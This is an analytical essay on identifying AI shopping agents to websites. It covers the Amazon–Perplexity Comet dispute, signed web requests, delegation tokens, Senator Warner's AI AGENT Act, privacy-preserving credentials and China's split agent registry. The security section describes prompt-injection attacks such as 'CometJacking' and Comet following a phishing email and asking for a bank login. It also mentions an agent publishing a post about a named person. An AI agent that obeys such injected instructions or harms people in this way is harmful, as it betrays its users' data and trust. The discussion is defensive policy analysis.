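Amazon's critics think it is mainly protecting its advertising. An agent doesn't look at sponsored products, and SiliconANGLE (2025) suggested that tens of billions of dollars could be at stake. Amazon disputes this and cites a degraded shopping experience, according to FindLaw. Amazon also has a competing product, Alexa for Shopping, which replaced its shopping assistant Rufus in May 2026 and answers questions typed into the store's search bar (Bloomberg Government, *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push*, 2026). Rufus covered only products sold on Amazon, whereas Comet can compare them with products from other shops.

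Because of these motives, an agent's user might not trust Amazon to use a disclosure only for security, even if the company's security concerns are valid.

Another worry is that shops might charge declared agents more. The Electronic Frontier Foundation cites research by the legal scholar Charles Duan, which estimated that the loss of airfare comparison services cost consumers $7.3 billion a year, with some fares rising by more than 20%. That research is about blocking comparison, and there is much less evidence that shops charge declared agents more. A shop that recognises an agent may offer a discount because it guesses that the agent has checked ten competitors, or charge more because it guesses that the customer set a limit of $700 and will never see the cheaper fare.

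A disclosure duty here lets whoever receives the information use it against the person who has to give it. A customer doesn't have to tell a shop that she has been comparing prices. If her agent must tell the shop that it is an agent, it reveals something close to that, and the shop can then block it. Limits on blocking, such as a right of access for registered agents, would remove much of this objection.

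### Testers and reporters who can't announce themselves

Some users' tasks would fail if their agent announced itself. The *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with the Knight First Amendment Institute in support of Perplexity, describes researchers who wanted to test whether housing and job websites discriminate by race or sex. They planned to create profiles of invented people and use software to search for homes and apply for jobs. Because the sites' terms forbade false profiles, the researchers feared prosecution under the CFAA and challenged the law in *Sandvig*.

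In 2018 the judge let part of their case go ahead. He wrote that collecting data automatically was "not meaningfully different from using a tape recorder instead of taking written notes". Two years later he ruled that their plans wouldn't violate the CFAA, because otherwise every website could decide what counts as a crime.

Civil-rights groups have long tested for housing discrimination by sending Black and white testers to ask about the same flat. In 1982 the U.S. Supreme Court let a Black tester sue a company that had lied to her about what was available. Nobody expected the testers to identify themselves. Researchers later ran a similar test online, using browser automation to send Airbnb hosts enquiries from guests who were identical except for their names. Hosts were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names. If each enquiry had been labelled "automated",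 hosts would probably have ignored most of them, and the researchers would have learned little about racial discrimination.

Journalists investigate companies in a similar way. ProPublica wrote a program that, like The Markup's disguised crawlers, passed for an ordinary Amazon customer, one without a Prime subscription. ProPublica found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many shoppers.

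Companies also make legal threats against such research. Meta threatened a New York University project in which volunteers shared the political advertisements that Facebook showed them. The ACLU cites a survey of 167 researchers in which more than 100 studies of X had stalled, changed direction or ended. Over half of those interviewed feared that X would sue them.

In its brief, the ACLU was arguing against criminal liability, which is much harsher than a disclosure rule with a research exception. Its examples also differ more than it suggests. ProPublica's program misled a server, but the Airbnb enquiries took up real hosts' time, and the ACLU also mentions researchers who ran bots on Twitter and Reddit. University of Zurich researchers did something similar on r/changemyview, which infuriated its members. Concealment from people needs a stronger justification than concealment from a company's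 software, even when the purpose is good.

An exception seems workable because testers need to hide only from the people and companies they test. A university ethics committee could know about the study beforehand, and a court could find out afterwards who ran it. Testers would be exempt from disclosure but would still have to be traceable and keep records. Limiting the exception to recognised institutions would be a mistake, because a tenant who suspects her letting agency of discrimination may want to run the same test with Comet.

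### Security, cost and customers' data

The most serious part of Amazon's reply concerns security, because an agent can fall for tricks that wouldn't work on its user. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Kaba cited a security report on "CometJacking", in which a single click could let an attacker use Comet's assistant to steal data. In another test, Comet opened an obvious phishing email, visited the fake site and asked its user for her bank login.

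This is a real difference between an agent and a person, and a shop that knows it is dealing with an agent could respond, for instance by asking the customer to confirm a new delivery address. But the appeals court found Amazon's security evidence unconvincing. Naming the agent also doesn't fix the weakness, and an attacker who has taken over an agent can still use its name.

Kaba pointed to Perplexity's terms, which give the company broad rights to collect customers' passwords, payment details and shopping histories. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, citing the court record, says Comet keeps passwords on the user's device. Both may be right, because companies often reserve rights they don't use. Amazon made a similar complaint about Muse, which it says appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says the details go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without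 seeing them. A customer can reasonably take that risk with her own data, but Amazon may have to deal with the refund if a thief empties her account.

Amazon also says it spent money tracing Comet and developing barriers that Perplexity then evaded. This is a weaker argument for a general transparency duty, because most of that money went toward trying to keep Comet out. Amazon would have had little reason to spend it if the company had been willing to let customers use the agent.

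Amazon's complaint that Comet may miss the best price, or fail to add an item to an existing delivery, is even weaker. Customers make bad choices without agents, and shops don't get to supervise those choices. The judges called this evidence of harm weak and abstract.

### When "tool" stops fitting

A user may owe extra duties even if the agent is only a tool. Drivers and drone pilots use tools too, and the law places more duties on them than on people on foot. Any extra duty should depend on whether the tool changes what other people have to worry about.

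Some software helps a customer use a website while she still chooses every action. A screen reader reads pages aloud to a blind customer, and a password manager fills in her login. The Electronic Frontier Foundation warns that a broad ban on unapproved software would let websites forbid both. An agent that buys the exact kettle she picked out isn't very different from these tools, since it decides only where to click.

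The comparison to a tool is weaker when the user leaves the choice to the agent, as with a request for a good hotel in New York. It is weaker still when the agent follows a standing instruction, such as keeping the house supplied with coffee, because nobody is there to notice a mistake or answer a question from the shop. When an agent starts its own sub-agents, the user may not know what most of them are doing.

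The agent MJ Rathbun is at the far end of this range. Its operator denied ordering the post about Scott Shambaugh, but if an agent is just its user's tool, the operator wrote that post. People can't consistently claim their agent's actions as their own to get it into a website, then disown them when it does serious harm there.

The Ninth Circuit seemed aware of the limit. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI lawsuits, quotes its finding that Perplexity's Comet assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it relies on direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers. But reliance on Perplexity makes the assistant less like the user's own tool, since an ordinary tool, such as a hammer, doesn't take instructions from its manufacturer while in use. Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers aren't passive when they direct the assistant, according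 to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), and that seems right as a description of how Comet works.

An agent can stop being simply the user's tool by making more decisions itself or by taking more direction from a company with its own interests. If Perplexity took a commission from one shop and steered customers towards it, the user would need disclosure more than Amazon would.

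The objection largely succeeds for an agent that runs in the user's browser, works at about her speed and does what she specified. If the agent had to announce itself, the shop would learn little relevant to harm and could easily exclude it. The objection fails for agents that make consequential choices while nobody is watching, because the shop then has a reason to ask for confirmation, which it wouldn't have if a person were at the keyboard.

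The same copy of Comet can do both kinds of work, and the two look alike to Amazon. To tell them apart, Amazon would need to know what the customer had authorised and be able to check that the authorisation came from her.

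## How an agent can prove where it comes from

Anyone can fake a user-agent string. IP addresses are harder to fake, but many firms rent machines from the same cloud companies, so an address may not show whose agent is using it. A shared password for each pair of provider and website would work for a few business partners but become unmanageable across the whole web. Engineers have mostly turned instead to digital signatures, which browsers, banks and phones already rely on.

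A digital signature uses two long numbers, called keys, that a computer generates together. The owner keeps one, the private key, secret and publishes the other, the public key. To sign a message, the owner's computer calculates a short code, the signature, from the message and the private key. Anyone who has the public key can check that the signature fits the message, but nobody can practically work out the private key from the public one. If someone changes a single letter of the message, the check fails.

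### Signed web requests

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for signing the requests that agents and crawlers send. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, an existing standard for signing parts of web traffic. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft. Suppose ChatGPT's cloud browser is looking for the flight to Lisbon. Under the draft, a signed request works like this:

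1. OpenAI generates a pair of keys and publishes the public one on its own website, at a standard address where other sites know to look.
2. Before the browser requests the airline's fares page, it lists the airline's domain name, the website that holds OpenAI's keys, the current time, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the key it is using. It signs this list with the private key.
3. The browser sends the request with the list and the signature in the headers.
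4. The airline's server fetches OpenAI's public keys, picks the one that matches the fingerprint, and checks the signature and the expiry time. It can keep a copy of the keys for later requests.

The airline and OpenAI don't need a prior agreement, so a two-person start-up with a website can sign requests the same way. The identifier is the web address, not the key, so OpenAI can replace its keys regularly and remain recognisable.

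Step four allows impersonation if the server looks up saved keys by fingerprint alone. An impostor could publish a key on his own site and visit the airline once, so that its server saves the key. He could then send a request that claims to come from ChatGPT but is signed with his own key. The server would find the key, accept the signature and attribute the visit to OpenAI. OpenAI couldn't detect this, because the server wouldn't contact its site. The draft therefore requires servers to check that the key belongs to the address the visitor gave.

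Someone who sees a signed request may be able to send it again, which is called a replay attack. The airline's name is in the signed list, so a copied signature won't work at a bank. But at the airline, a copy of the minimum version works for any page and any form until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours, and the signature in their example lasts about three hours.

For a booking, I'd want the agent to sign more than the minimum. It can sign the exact page, so that nobody can reuse a signature from the fares page at the checkout, and a fingerprint of the form's contents, so that nobody can substitute another passenger's name. The draft leaves both optional, partly because most automated traffic only reads pages. An airline can also require a single-use number in each signature and refuse any number it has seen before.

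A stolen private key is a more serious problem. OpenAI could remove the matching public key from its site, but a server that had saved a copy might accept the thief's signatures until it refreshed that copy. The draft provides no way to warn servers sooner.

A valid signature proves only that someone with a key published at that address signed the list. It doesn't prove that the agent is honest, that the user asked for the flight, or that OpenAI was in control. A fraudster can buy a domain name, publish a key and sign every request, then buy another name when websites block the first. Meunier and Major accept this limitation because they designed the system to let honest agents identify themselves to websites.

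### Permission from the user

An airline that receives a genuine signature from OpenAI still can't tell whether the customer asked for the flight or the agent misread an email. A delegation credential can help. It is a signed digital statement that a particular user has allowed a particular agent to take certain actions until a set time.

Most agents that work in a user's account use her login, so the website can't tell their actions from hers. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, South (2025) calls this impersonation and argues for replacing it with delegation, in which the agent proves what it is allowed to do and stays distinguishable from its user. South led the paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard.

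The paper builds on OAuth, the system behind the screen that asks whether an app may see your calendar. A flight booking could work like this:

1. The agent sends the user to the airline's own login page, so she doesn't give the agent her password.
2. The page shows what the agent wants permission to do, such as buy one return ticket from Boston to Lisbon in May for less than $700, by midnight. She approves.
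3. The airline's login server issues a token, a piece of signed data that identifies her account, the agent, the limits and the expiry time.
4. The agent presents the token when it books. The booking system checks the signature, the time and the limits, and refuses an $850 ticket.
5. If the agent asks a sub-agent to compare fares, it exchanges its token for a narrower one that allows searching but not buying.

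Ordinary OAuth permissions are often broad, but *Trust Me, I'm Your Agent* describes an extension called RAR that allows finer limits. In the paper's example, an agent has four hours to read three months of purchase history for one class of customer and one purpose, and it may not pass the permission on.

In this example, the airline issues the token. In an earlier paper, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South and colleagues proposed a version that could work across services. One token identifies the user, another describes the agent, and a third links them and records what the user has allowed the agent to do.

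Step five is the least settled. South warns that agents which start sub-agents create long chains of permission, with no clear way to narrow the permission at each link. If the main agent copied its token to six sub-agents, each might buy a $690 ticket, and all six requests could look valid to the airline. Giving each sub-agent a separate, narrower token would prevent this. It would also help an investigator trace the chain back, if each token recorded which agent had passed the permission on.

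People who get thousands of requests will approve them without reading, so asking the user about every step isn't a good solution. But broad permission in advance gives the agent more power than it needs for any one task. For the Lisbon trip, permission with a price limit and an expiry time seems a reasonable compromise, since she has to approve only once.

A token also can't show that the agent is still working for her. If a malicious web page takes over the agent through prompt injection, the token stays valid. The limits are still useful, because the attacker can't spend $5,000 with a token that allows only $700.

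The signature and the token reveal different things about the same booking:

| Who | What the signed request reveals | What the delegation credential reveals |
|---|---|---|
| User | Nothing, unless OpenAI shows her | What the agent asked to do |
| Airline | Whose key signed the request | Which account gave permission, to which agent, and with what limits |
| OpenAI | That the airline fetched its public keys | What the user allowed |
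| Firm running a sub-agent | Nothing about the user | The sub-agent's own limits, and perhaps a code for the user |
| Company that screens the airline's traffic | The same as the airline, and the same for other sites it screens | Possibly the whole token |

An airline needs a passenger's name anyway, but many services don't, and some newer credentials use cryptography to hide it from them.

None of this happens when an agent uses a customer's own browser and passes for her. South points out that such agents bypass the controls built for software. Website operators who want tokens therefore have to give agents a reason to use a separate entry point.

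### Access in return for registration

Providers currently have a good reason not to have their agents identify themselves, since identified agents are easier to block. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, would require large platforms to admit registered agents, and in exchange the agents' providers would have to accept duties to their users. His office's *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026) presents the plan largely as competition policy, because dominant platforms could otherwise shut out rival agents.

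The June discussion draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), covers online platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the previous year. Amazon would qualify. The airline in the Lisbon example might not, since even the largest American airlines carry fewer than 50 million passengers a month, though frequent-flyer members might count. The office's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* gives travel booking as an example of what agents could do, but the right of access might apply only on very large travel sites.

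Each covered platform would have to maintain an interface that lets users' chosen agents shop, post and change account settings on the same terms as the users. An agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before the agent used the interface. The FTC could let providers register by stating that they meet the requirements, and it or an approved certification body would have 180 days to evaluate each registration. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the same main components in the version that Warner introduced in July.

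The draft requires that an agent's request on a user's behalf be "verifiable" and that the user can easily withdraw her permission. That calls for something like a delegation credential, but the draft doesn't expressly require the provider to record her name. Amazon would usually know her name anyway, because the agent would be working in her account. CyberScoop described a tighter link than the draft requires, reporting that providers would have to link each agent to the identity of its human operator.

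The registry would also include some individuals, because under the draft, someone who runs an agent only for herself is a provider. A hobbyist with an open-source agent would have to register personally to get guaranteed access, while a ChatGPT user would not. This is a much heavier burden on the hobbyist, who may also care more about privacy.

Registered agents would have to protect users' data, follow their instructions and avoid benefiting at their expense. They couldn't use the data for advertising or hand a user's authority to another company's agent without her specific permission. A user could ask to see her agent's real-time records.

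But the draft lets the user have those records deleted. That is sensible if the records are for her benefit, since they may reveal a lot about her life, but it makes them less useful to anyone she harms. A person who sent an agent to defraud people could have the evidence deleted, unless another law required the provider to keep it.

The exchange seems fairly balanced when the provider is honest and the platform is large. A platform could set security standards, charge an agent that checked a price thousands of times an hour, and turn away agents that were unregistered or repeatedly helped with fraud. Warner's office defends registration by pointing to the quiz app that collected Facebook users' data for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The app shows how software can pose as a service to its users.

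A platform that refused an agent on security grounds would have to give its reasons to the provider and the FTC. The provider could fix the problem or appeal. This would ease much of the worry about Amazon, because it could no longer use disclosure simply to exclude a rival. Amazon would also have to give competing agents access equivalent to that of its own agents.

Guaranteed access only gives companies an incentive to identify their agents. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and deal with the platform as if they were the user. Perplexity could presumably keep Comet out of the registry, give up guaranteed access and continue to argue with Amazon in court.

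Being in the registry wouldn't prove that an agent behaves well, either. If the FTC accepted a provider's own statement and registered its agents before evaluating it, registration might at first prove only that the provider had submitted a statement.

### What critics of the bill say

In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Rutgers law professor Goodman (2026) doubts that anyone can yet govern agents the way the draft requires. Goodman argues that reliable records of what an agent did and why aren't available, especially when several agents work together.

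The main difficulty is showing why an agent acted. A provider can keep the records of actions that the draft bill requires, such as an agent's purchase of a $690 ticket at 14:05, and these would settle many disputes with an airline. They wouldn't show whether the agent had been loyal to its user, which the bill also requires and which is harder to judge.

Loyalty is hard partly because people don't fully state what they want. Suppose the agent books a cheap flight with a tight connection. It may have guessed that the customer cared most about price, or its provider may have a deal with the airline. Goodman warns that an honest mistake could be hard to tell from self-dealing.

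Goodman also worries that the registration requirement may assume more independence than the FTC now has, because in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies. An administration could, for example, pressure the FTC to remove a provider whose agents helped people organise protests. Letting providers challenge their removal in court would reduce that risk, though a start-up might run out of money before the case was decided.

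Goodman doesn't think the missing technology is fatal to the bill, because governments can push companies to develop it. But she notes that the European Union has struggled to make Apple and Meta open their systems under its law on large platforms. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that guaranteed access might give attackers more ways into a platform. The bill is before the Senate Commerce Committee, so these provisions could change considerably.

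### Unfinished standards

The bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, 180 days to identify open standards for agents, or develop them if none exist. The draft calls for standards that cover, among other things, limited and revocable permissions, ways to check an agent's registration, and records that others can audit. NIST has started on some of this work. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for AI agents, which proposed a project to show how companies could apply existing standards.

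Much of the technical work is happening at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Meunier (2025) announced two early drafts of Web Bot Auth in May 2025, and by September 2026 an IETF working group had taken over the proposal. It is still a draft, and the current version expires in March 2027 unless someone replaces it. Some agents already use an older format, so websites may have to read both the old and current formats for a while.

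A related effort covers credentials for pieces of running software, which could help a company tell two running copies of the same agent apart. According to notes from an IETF meeting in July, its authors had mostly details left to resolve and hoped to finish by November.

Traceability across several services is at an earlier stage. Today each firm may have accurate logs, but nobody can easily join them up. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed common formats for recording who started a task, on whose authority an agent acted, and how its permissions changed. Services would pass a reference along with each request. If a sub-agent booked the wrong hotel, an investigator could use the reference to match the hotel's log to those of the main agent and its provider.

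The IETF declined the request in July, but held a session on the subject at its November meeting in San Francisco. Flanagan, who wrote about that meeting, expects that deciding what information to pass between services will be at least as hard as building the mechanisms. For instance, an airline doesn't need to know that the passenger is flying to a job interview.

### Few agents sign so far

There is little good data on how many agents sign their requests. Meunier and Major note that most web requests are unsigned, which is unsurprising because people's browsers don't sign them either. ChatGPT's cloud browser does sign its requests, and Cloudflare and some other security firms can check signatures for their customers.

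Signing is probably still far from widespread adoption, because most of the agent traffic HUMAN Security detects comes from products that run on the user's own machine. Signing suits cloud agents better, because the provider can keep the private key on its own servers. If every copy of a desktop program contained the same private key, someone would soon extract it. Giving each copy its own key would avoid this, but websites could then use the key to recognise the user.

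### Would a few companies become gatekeepers?

Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google, and both companies could gain if websites came to expect signatures. Cloudflare sells protection against bots, and Google runs agents that websites would recognise by name. A small provider might sign its requests equally well and still be blocked.

The protocol itself doesn't require a gatekeeper. A provider needs only a website, which costs a few dollars a year, and doesn't need a licence from Cloudflare or anyone else. Websites can check signatures themselves. An open system is also better for small firms than the outcome South fears, in which each large vendor builds its own identity system and everyone else has to connect to all of them.

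An airline that receives a valid signature from an unknown start-up still has to decide whether to admit its agent. By design, the protocol does not specify how anyone earns trust. The easiest policy is to admit any agent on Cloudflare's list of verified bots. Cloudflare handles traffic for roughly a fifth of websites, so its decision whether to list the agent could matter more to the start-up than any single airline's decision to admit it.

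Something similar happened with email. For years, mail servers have been able to sign messages with a key that the sender's domain publishes. Anyone can do this, including spammers, so a valid signature doesn't guarantee delivery. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to authenticate their mail, which turned a mostly voluntary practice into a condition of reaching a large part of the public. The requirement probably reduced impersonation, and it showed that two companies could make identification compulsory without legislation.

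A "Signature Agent Card", proposed in an IETF draft, might help unfamiliar providers. It is a file in which a provider states its identity, its agents' purpose, how many requests to expect and which keys they use. A website could let an unknown agent in at a low speed and measure whether it kept to the stated rate, though nothing makes the provider tell the truth about its agents' purpose.

Warner's bill constrains the gatekeepers more directly, through the appeals and the required reasons for refusal. The draft also bars the FTC from recognising a certification body that a single agent provider or large platform controls, or that gets most of its revenue from one. This safeguard is useful but leaves an obvious gap, since a body could still get a third of its revenue from each of three large companies. The right of access would also cover only the largest platforms, so a screening company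 that blocked a start-up from thousands of smaller shops might not have to explain why.

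## When identifying the agent exposes the person, and how to prevent it

A provider that wants websites to trust its agents can give those sites a lasting identifier for each agent, a history of its good behaviour and proof of what the user allowed. But a record of everything one agent did is usually also a record of what one person wanted, because the agent does what somebody asked. This is the main drawback of giving agents transparency duties that people don't have. Even if the law lets people act without identifying themselves, these duties can take much of that freedom from anyone who uses an agent.

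How much she loses depends largely on linkability, because separate actions reveal far more once others can connect them.

### A clinic, a recruiter and a landlord

Suppose Nina, a pharmacist, lives in an American city of 3.4 million people. On Monday her agent asks a local clinic about treatment for a condition that one person in 500 has. On Thursday it goes back to ask whether any doctor there speaks Portuguese, which matters to one person in 100. It also asks a local recruiter about jobs for pharmacists, and a landlord about a type of flat that one person in 200 is looking for. (The proportions are only illustrative.)

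The agent hasn't given anyone her name. To see whether these facts identify her anyway, it helps to count information in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that cuts a group in half. The United States has about 340 million people, so one answer leaves 170 million, two leave 85 million, and 28 leave about 1.3. That is why roughly 28 bits are enough to single out one American. (The exact figure is the base-2 logarithm of 340 million, or 28.3.)

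A fact that is true of one person in *n* provides log₂ *n* bits of identifying information. One person in 1,000 is a pharmacist, so knowing that someone is a pharmacist provides about 10 bits.

| Fact about Nina | Who learns it | How common | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in this city | All three | 1 in 100 | 6.6 |
| Has the condition | Clinic | 1 in 500 | 9.0 |
| Wants a doctor who speaks Portuguese | Clinic | 1 in 100 | 6.6 |
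| Is a pharmacist | Recruiter | 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 |
| Wants that type of flat | Landlord | 1 in 200 | 7.6 |

The total is about 40 bits, far more than 28. If the facts are independent, one person in a trillion fits all five, so Nina is almost certainly the only person in the country who does. Real facts overlap, since people who change jobs often move house too, so the true total would be lower. But even if the combination were a thousand times more common, fewer than one other American would fit on average.

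Whether anyone can add these facts together depends on the identifier that her agent shows.

| What the agent shows | What the clinic can work out | What all three can work out by comparing identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| One permanent identifier | Both questions came from one of about 68 people | All five facts, which fit only Nina |
| A different pseudonym for each site | The same | Nothing more than each knows already |
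| A fresh identifier for each visit | One of 6,800 people asked on Monday, and one of 34,000 on Thursday | Nothing more, and no site can link its own visits |

If the identifier is permanent, the sites may not need the arithmetic, because Nina gives the landlord her name when she applies for the flat and the clinic's records contain the same identifier. Flanagan points out that trackers and data brokers already piece together people's web browsing, and worries that reliable agent identifiers would give them much more information to use.

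A different pseudonym for each site prevents this matching. Nina's software can calculate each pseudonym from a secret number and the site's web address. The clinic then sees the same pseudonym every time, but nobody without the secret number can match it to the one the recruiter sees. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025) lists this among eight properties that identity systems need, on the assumption that personal data will leak and AI will make it easier to draw inferences from it.

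The same paper's proposal would also make separate visits to one site unlinkable unless the user chooses otherwise. A fresh identifier for each visit would achieve that, much as a session ID does for a drone, but the clinic then couldn't recognise an agent that had already filled its calendar with false bookings. A separate pseudonym for each site seems the better default, with a fresh one for questions that people would rather ask once and forget.

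Neither option helps much if Nina gives all three sites the same email address, or if her agent works in her own browser and the sites all see her home IP address. The clinic will also need her name once she becomes a patient. Pseudonyms mostly protect her before that, when she might look at five clinics and thirty landlords before choosing one of each. If her agent had a permanent identifier, the landlord she rents from could link her name to her visits to all the others.

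### What a request reveals about its purpose

A person who searches for a flat herself enters a price and an area in a search form and doesn't have to give her reasons. An agent may pass those reasons on because they help the other side answer. For example, Nina's agent might write that she needs a ground-floor flat by April because she will be recovering from surgery.

Flanagan gives a similar example. Visits to several airline websites show that a person may be planning a trip, but her instructions to the agent might also show that the flight has to suit a medical condition, stay under a certain price and get her to a job interview that her employer doesn't know about. They also show which decisions she was willing to leave to software.

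Delegation credentials can leak information in the same way. If the airline can read the $700 limit in the credential for the Lisbon trip, it knows the most the customer will pay.

Security checks can also expose the person using an agent. *AgentDID* (2026) proposes a system in which services check an agent's current condition as well as its identity, so they don't have to rely on a credential issued long ago. The paper acknowledges that these checks may involve details of the task and its progress, and that repeated checks could reveal sensitive patterns. It leaves the solution to future work.

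The easiest remedy is for agents to send less information. The landlord needs to know the floor and the date, so Nina's agent could leave out the surgery. Providers could test for this before releasing an agent by giving it a task and a private reason for it, then counting how often the reason appears in its messages.

### Proving a fact without giving a name

Often a website needs only one fact about the person behind an agent. A wine shop has to know that an adult authorised the order, but not which adult. *Selective disclosure* lets someone show part of a credential and hide the rest. A common version works like this:

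1. A public office checks Nina's papers and lists some facts about her, such as her name, her address and that she is over 18.
2. It adds a long random number to each fact and calculates a fingerprint of the two together. It signs the list of fingerprints and gives Nina the list, the facts and the random numbers.
3. When the wine shop asks about her age, her agent sends the signed list, the fact "over 18" and the random number that goes with it.
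4. The shop calculates the fingerprint, finds it on the list and checks the office's signature.

Without the random numbers, the shop could guess the address by calculating the fingerprint of every address in the city and seeing which one was on her list.

This hides Nina's name, but the signature on the list is the same each time, so it can serve as a permanent identifier. He and colleagues find this flaw in the European Union's planned digital wallets. EU law forbids issuers from tracking how people use their credentials, yet the planned formats repeat the same signature. An issuer that sees a signature again, perhaps because a shop shares it, can recognise whose credential it is. A wallet can collect a batch of credentials and use each one once. That stops two shops from matching their records, but the issuer could still recognise every credential in the batch.

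A *zero-knowledge proof* avoids the repeated signature. It convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a well-known illustration, a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls are different colours, without telling him which is red and which is green. He holds them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If she were bluffing, she would be right half the time, so her chance of getting 20 answers right in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 right answers he is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

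Real systems use calculations on signed data instead of balls, and can fit the whole exchange into a single message. To buy the wine, Nina's agent would prove three things together: that a recognised office signed a credential, that the credential gives a birth date at least 18 years ago, and that its holder gave this agent permission that is still valid. The message contains neither the birth date nor the signature, and her software makes a new proof for every order. The shop learns that a verified adult authorised the purchase. Even if the shop and the office worked together, they couldn't use the proof to find out who she is.

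The agent can use the same technique to prove that the ticket price is within its $700 limit without revealing the limit. It should do this only for a fare it is ready to buy. Otherwise an airline could narrow down the limit by asking for proofs at $500, $600, $650 and so on until the agent failed to produce one.

He and colleagues trace this idea to the cryptographer David Chaum, who argued in 1985 that people could make transactions safely without identifying themselves. It hasn't spread further partly because organisations have built their procedures around ordinary identifiers. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* says that anonymous credentials offer the right protection in theory but disrupt those procedures, so it proposes private identifiers that people can still type into or print on a form.

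A perfect zero-knowledge proof, however, hides too much for anyone to trace an agent to the person behind it. If an agent defrauds the wine shop, the shop can show the police that a verified adult authorised it, but not which of roughly 260 million American adults did. To identify that person, somebody must be able to open a record of who authorised the agent.

### Splitting the record between two bodies

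If a sealed register lists every agent with its user, a single hacker, corrupt clerk or improper order could expose everyone in it. In July 2026, He and colleagues described a Chinese system that divides the register between two government agencies. They call this "split-knowledge binding", after the practice of dividing a secret key so that nobody holds all of it.

If Nina lived in China, she would link an agent to herself as follows:

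1. She opens an app from the State Information Center, which sends her to the Ministry of Public Security's identity service. The service scans her face and checks that she is a live person.
2. The ministry confirms to the Center that she is real and gives it a reference number for her. Any other organisation would get a different number.
3. The Center issues her a digital identity without learning her name.
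4. She installs a small program from the Center wherever her agent runs. The agent creates a pair of keys, and the Center files the public key under her reference number.
5. The Center issues a credential, which states only that a verified person stands behind the agent.

When a website requires accountability, the agent uses the credential to make a new proof for that request, and the website keeps the proof. A third body, the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which runs the .cn domain, gives each agent an address that looks like an email address.

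| Who | What they hold | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | Nina's name and reference number | Which agents are hers |
| State Information Center | Her reference number, her agents and their public keys | Her name |
| CNNIC | Each agent's address and public key | Any link to a person |
| Website | The agent's address and proofs of its requests | Her name, unless she gives it |

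To open a record, a legal authority first orders the Center to hand over an agent's reference number, then orders the ministry to say whose number it is. Only the authority sees both answers. Someone whom the agent has harmed can't look up the owner and has to persuade the authorities to act. The paper defends this restriction by arguing that private look-ups would also help the companies the system is meant to keep out.

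Each agency can log its own step, but no auditor can currently match the two logs, because anyone who could would hold both halves of the secret. The authority doesn't tell Nina that it has identified her, and neither agency could tell her, since the Center doesn't know her name and the ministry doesn't know which agent was involved.

A thief who breaks into one agency gets half of a register, which is useless without the other half. Splitting the register therefore protects better than a single database against theft, but not against a state that compels both agencies. He and colleagues say that no technical control would block an improper order, and if the law allowed it, officials could match the two halves in bulk. The arrangement also fails if an investigator passes names to a company.

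The paper concedes that threshold encryption would resist abuse better. Several parties would each hold part of a key, and nobody could read a name until, say, three of five agreed to use their parts. It objects that in practice the state would appoint the key-holders. That is probably true in China, but another country could give one part to a court, one to the bar association and one to a privacy group.

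A more ordinary danger is that websites could compare records. An agent's address is the same everywhere, so it works like the permanent identifier in Nina's example. The clinic, the recruiter and the landlord could use it to match their records, and the landlord knows her name. He et al. acknowledge that websites could build such a profile but describe it as a profile of an agent, not of a person, a distinction that makes little difference in Nina's case.

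She could protect herself by linking three agents and using one for each purpose, because websites can't tell that the agents have the same owner. The Center can tell, since it files them all under her reference number. Giving each agent a different number would prevent this, but would make it harder to cut off all of a fraudster's agents at once. When an authorised government agency formally asks, the Center can already cut off a person's agents without knowing who the person is. The paper doesn't settle which agencies count as authorised or how someone could appeal.

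Nearly everything known about this design comes from insiders. The paper discloses that its lead author runs a company that helped build the system and owns shares in the joint venture that operates it. It is unusually frank about the design's weaknesses, but outsiders can't inspect the system to confirm that the two halves stay separate.

### What China's rules require

The Ministry of Public Security's *Measures for the Administration of the National Network Identity Authentication Public Service* (2025), in force since 15 July 2025, are the published legal basis for the ministry's half of the system. They let people apply for a "network number", a string of letters and digits that contains no readable personal details. When the law requires a platform to verify a user's identity but not to keep her documents, the service gives the platform only the result of the check. The platform must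 also offer equal service to people who prove their identity another way.

The main gaps are the exceptions. The service needs people's separate consent to use their data for anything other than checking identities, "except where laws or administrative regulations provide otherwise". When the law requires secrecy, it may also withhold information about how it handles their data.

Applying for a network number is voluntary, but the number is for services where the law already requires real-name checks. Someone who declines it must still prove her identity another way, and may end up giving the platform more personal information. Before the rules were final, CHRD and ARTICLE 19 warned in *China’s Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025) that the draft would further restrict free expression and hinder the work of human rights defenders.

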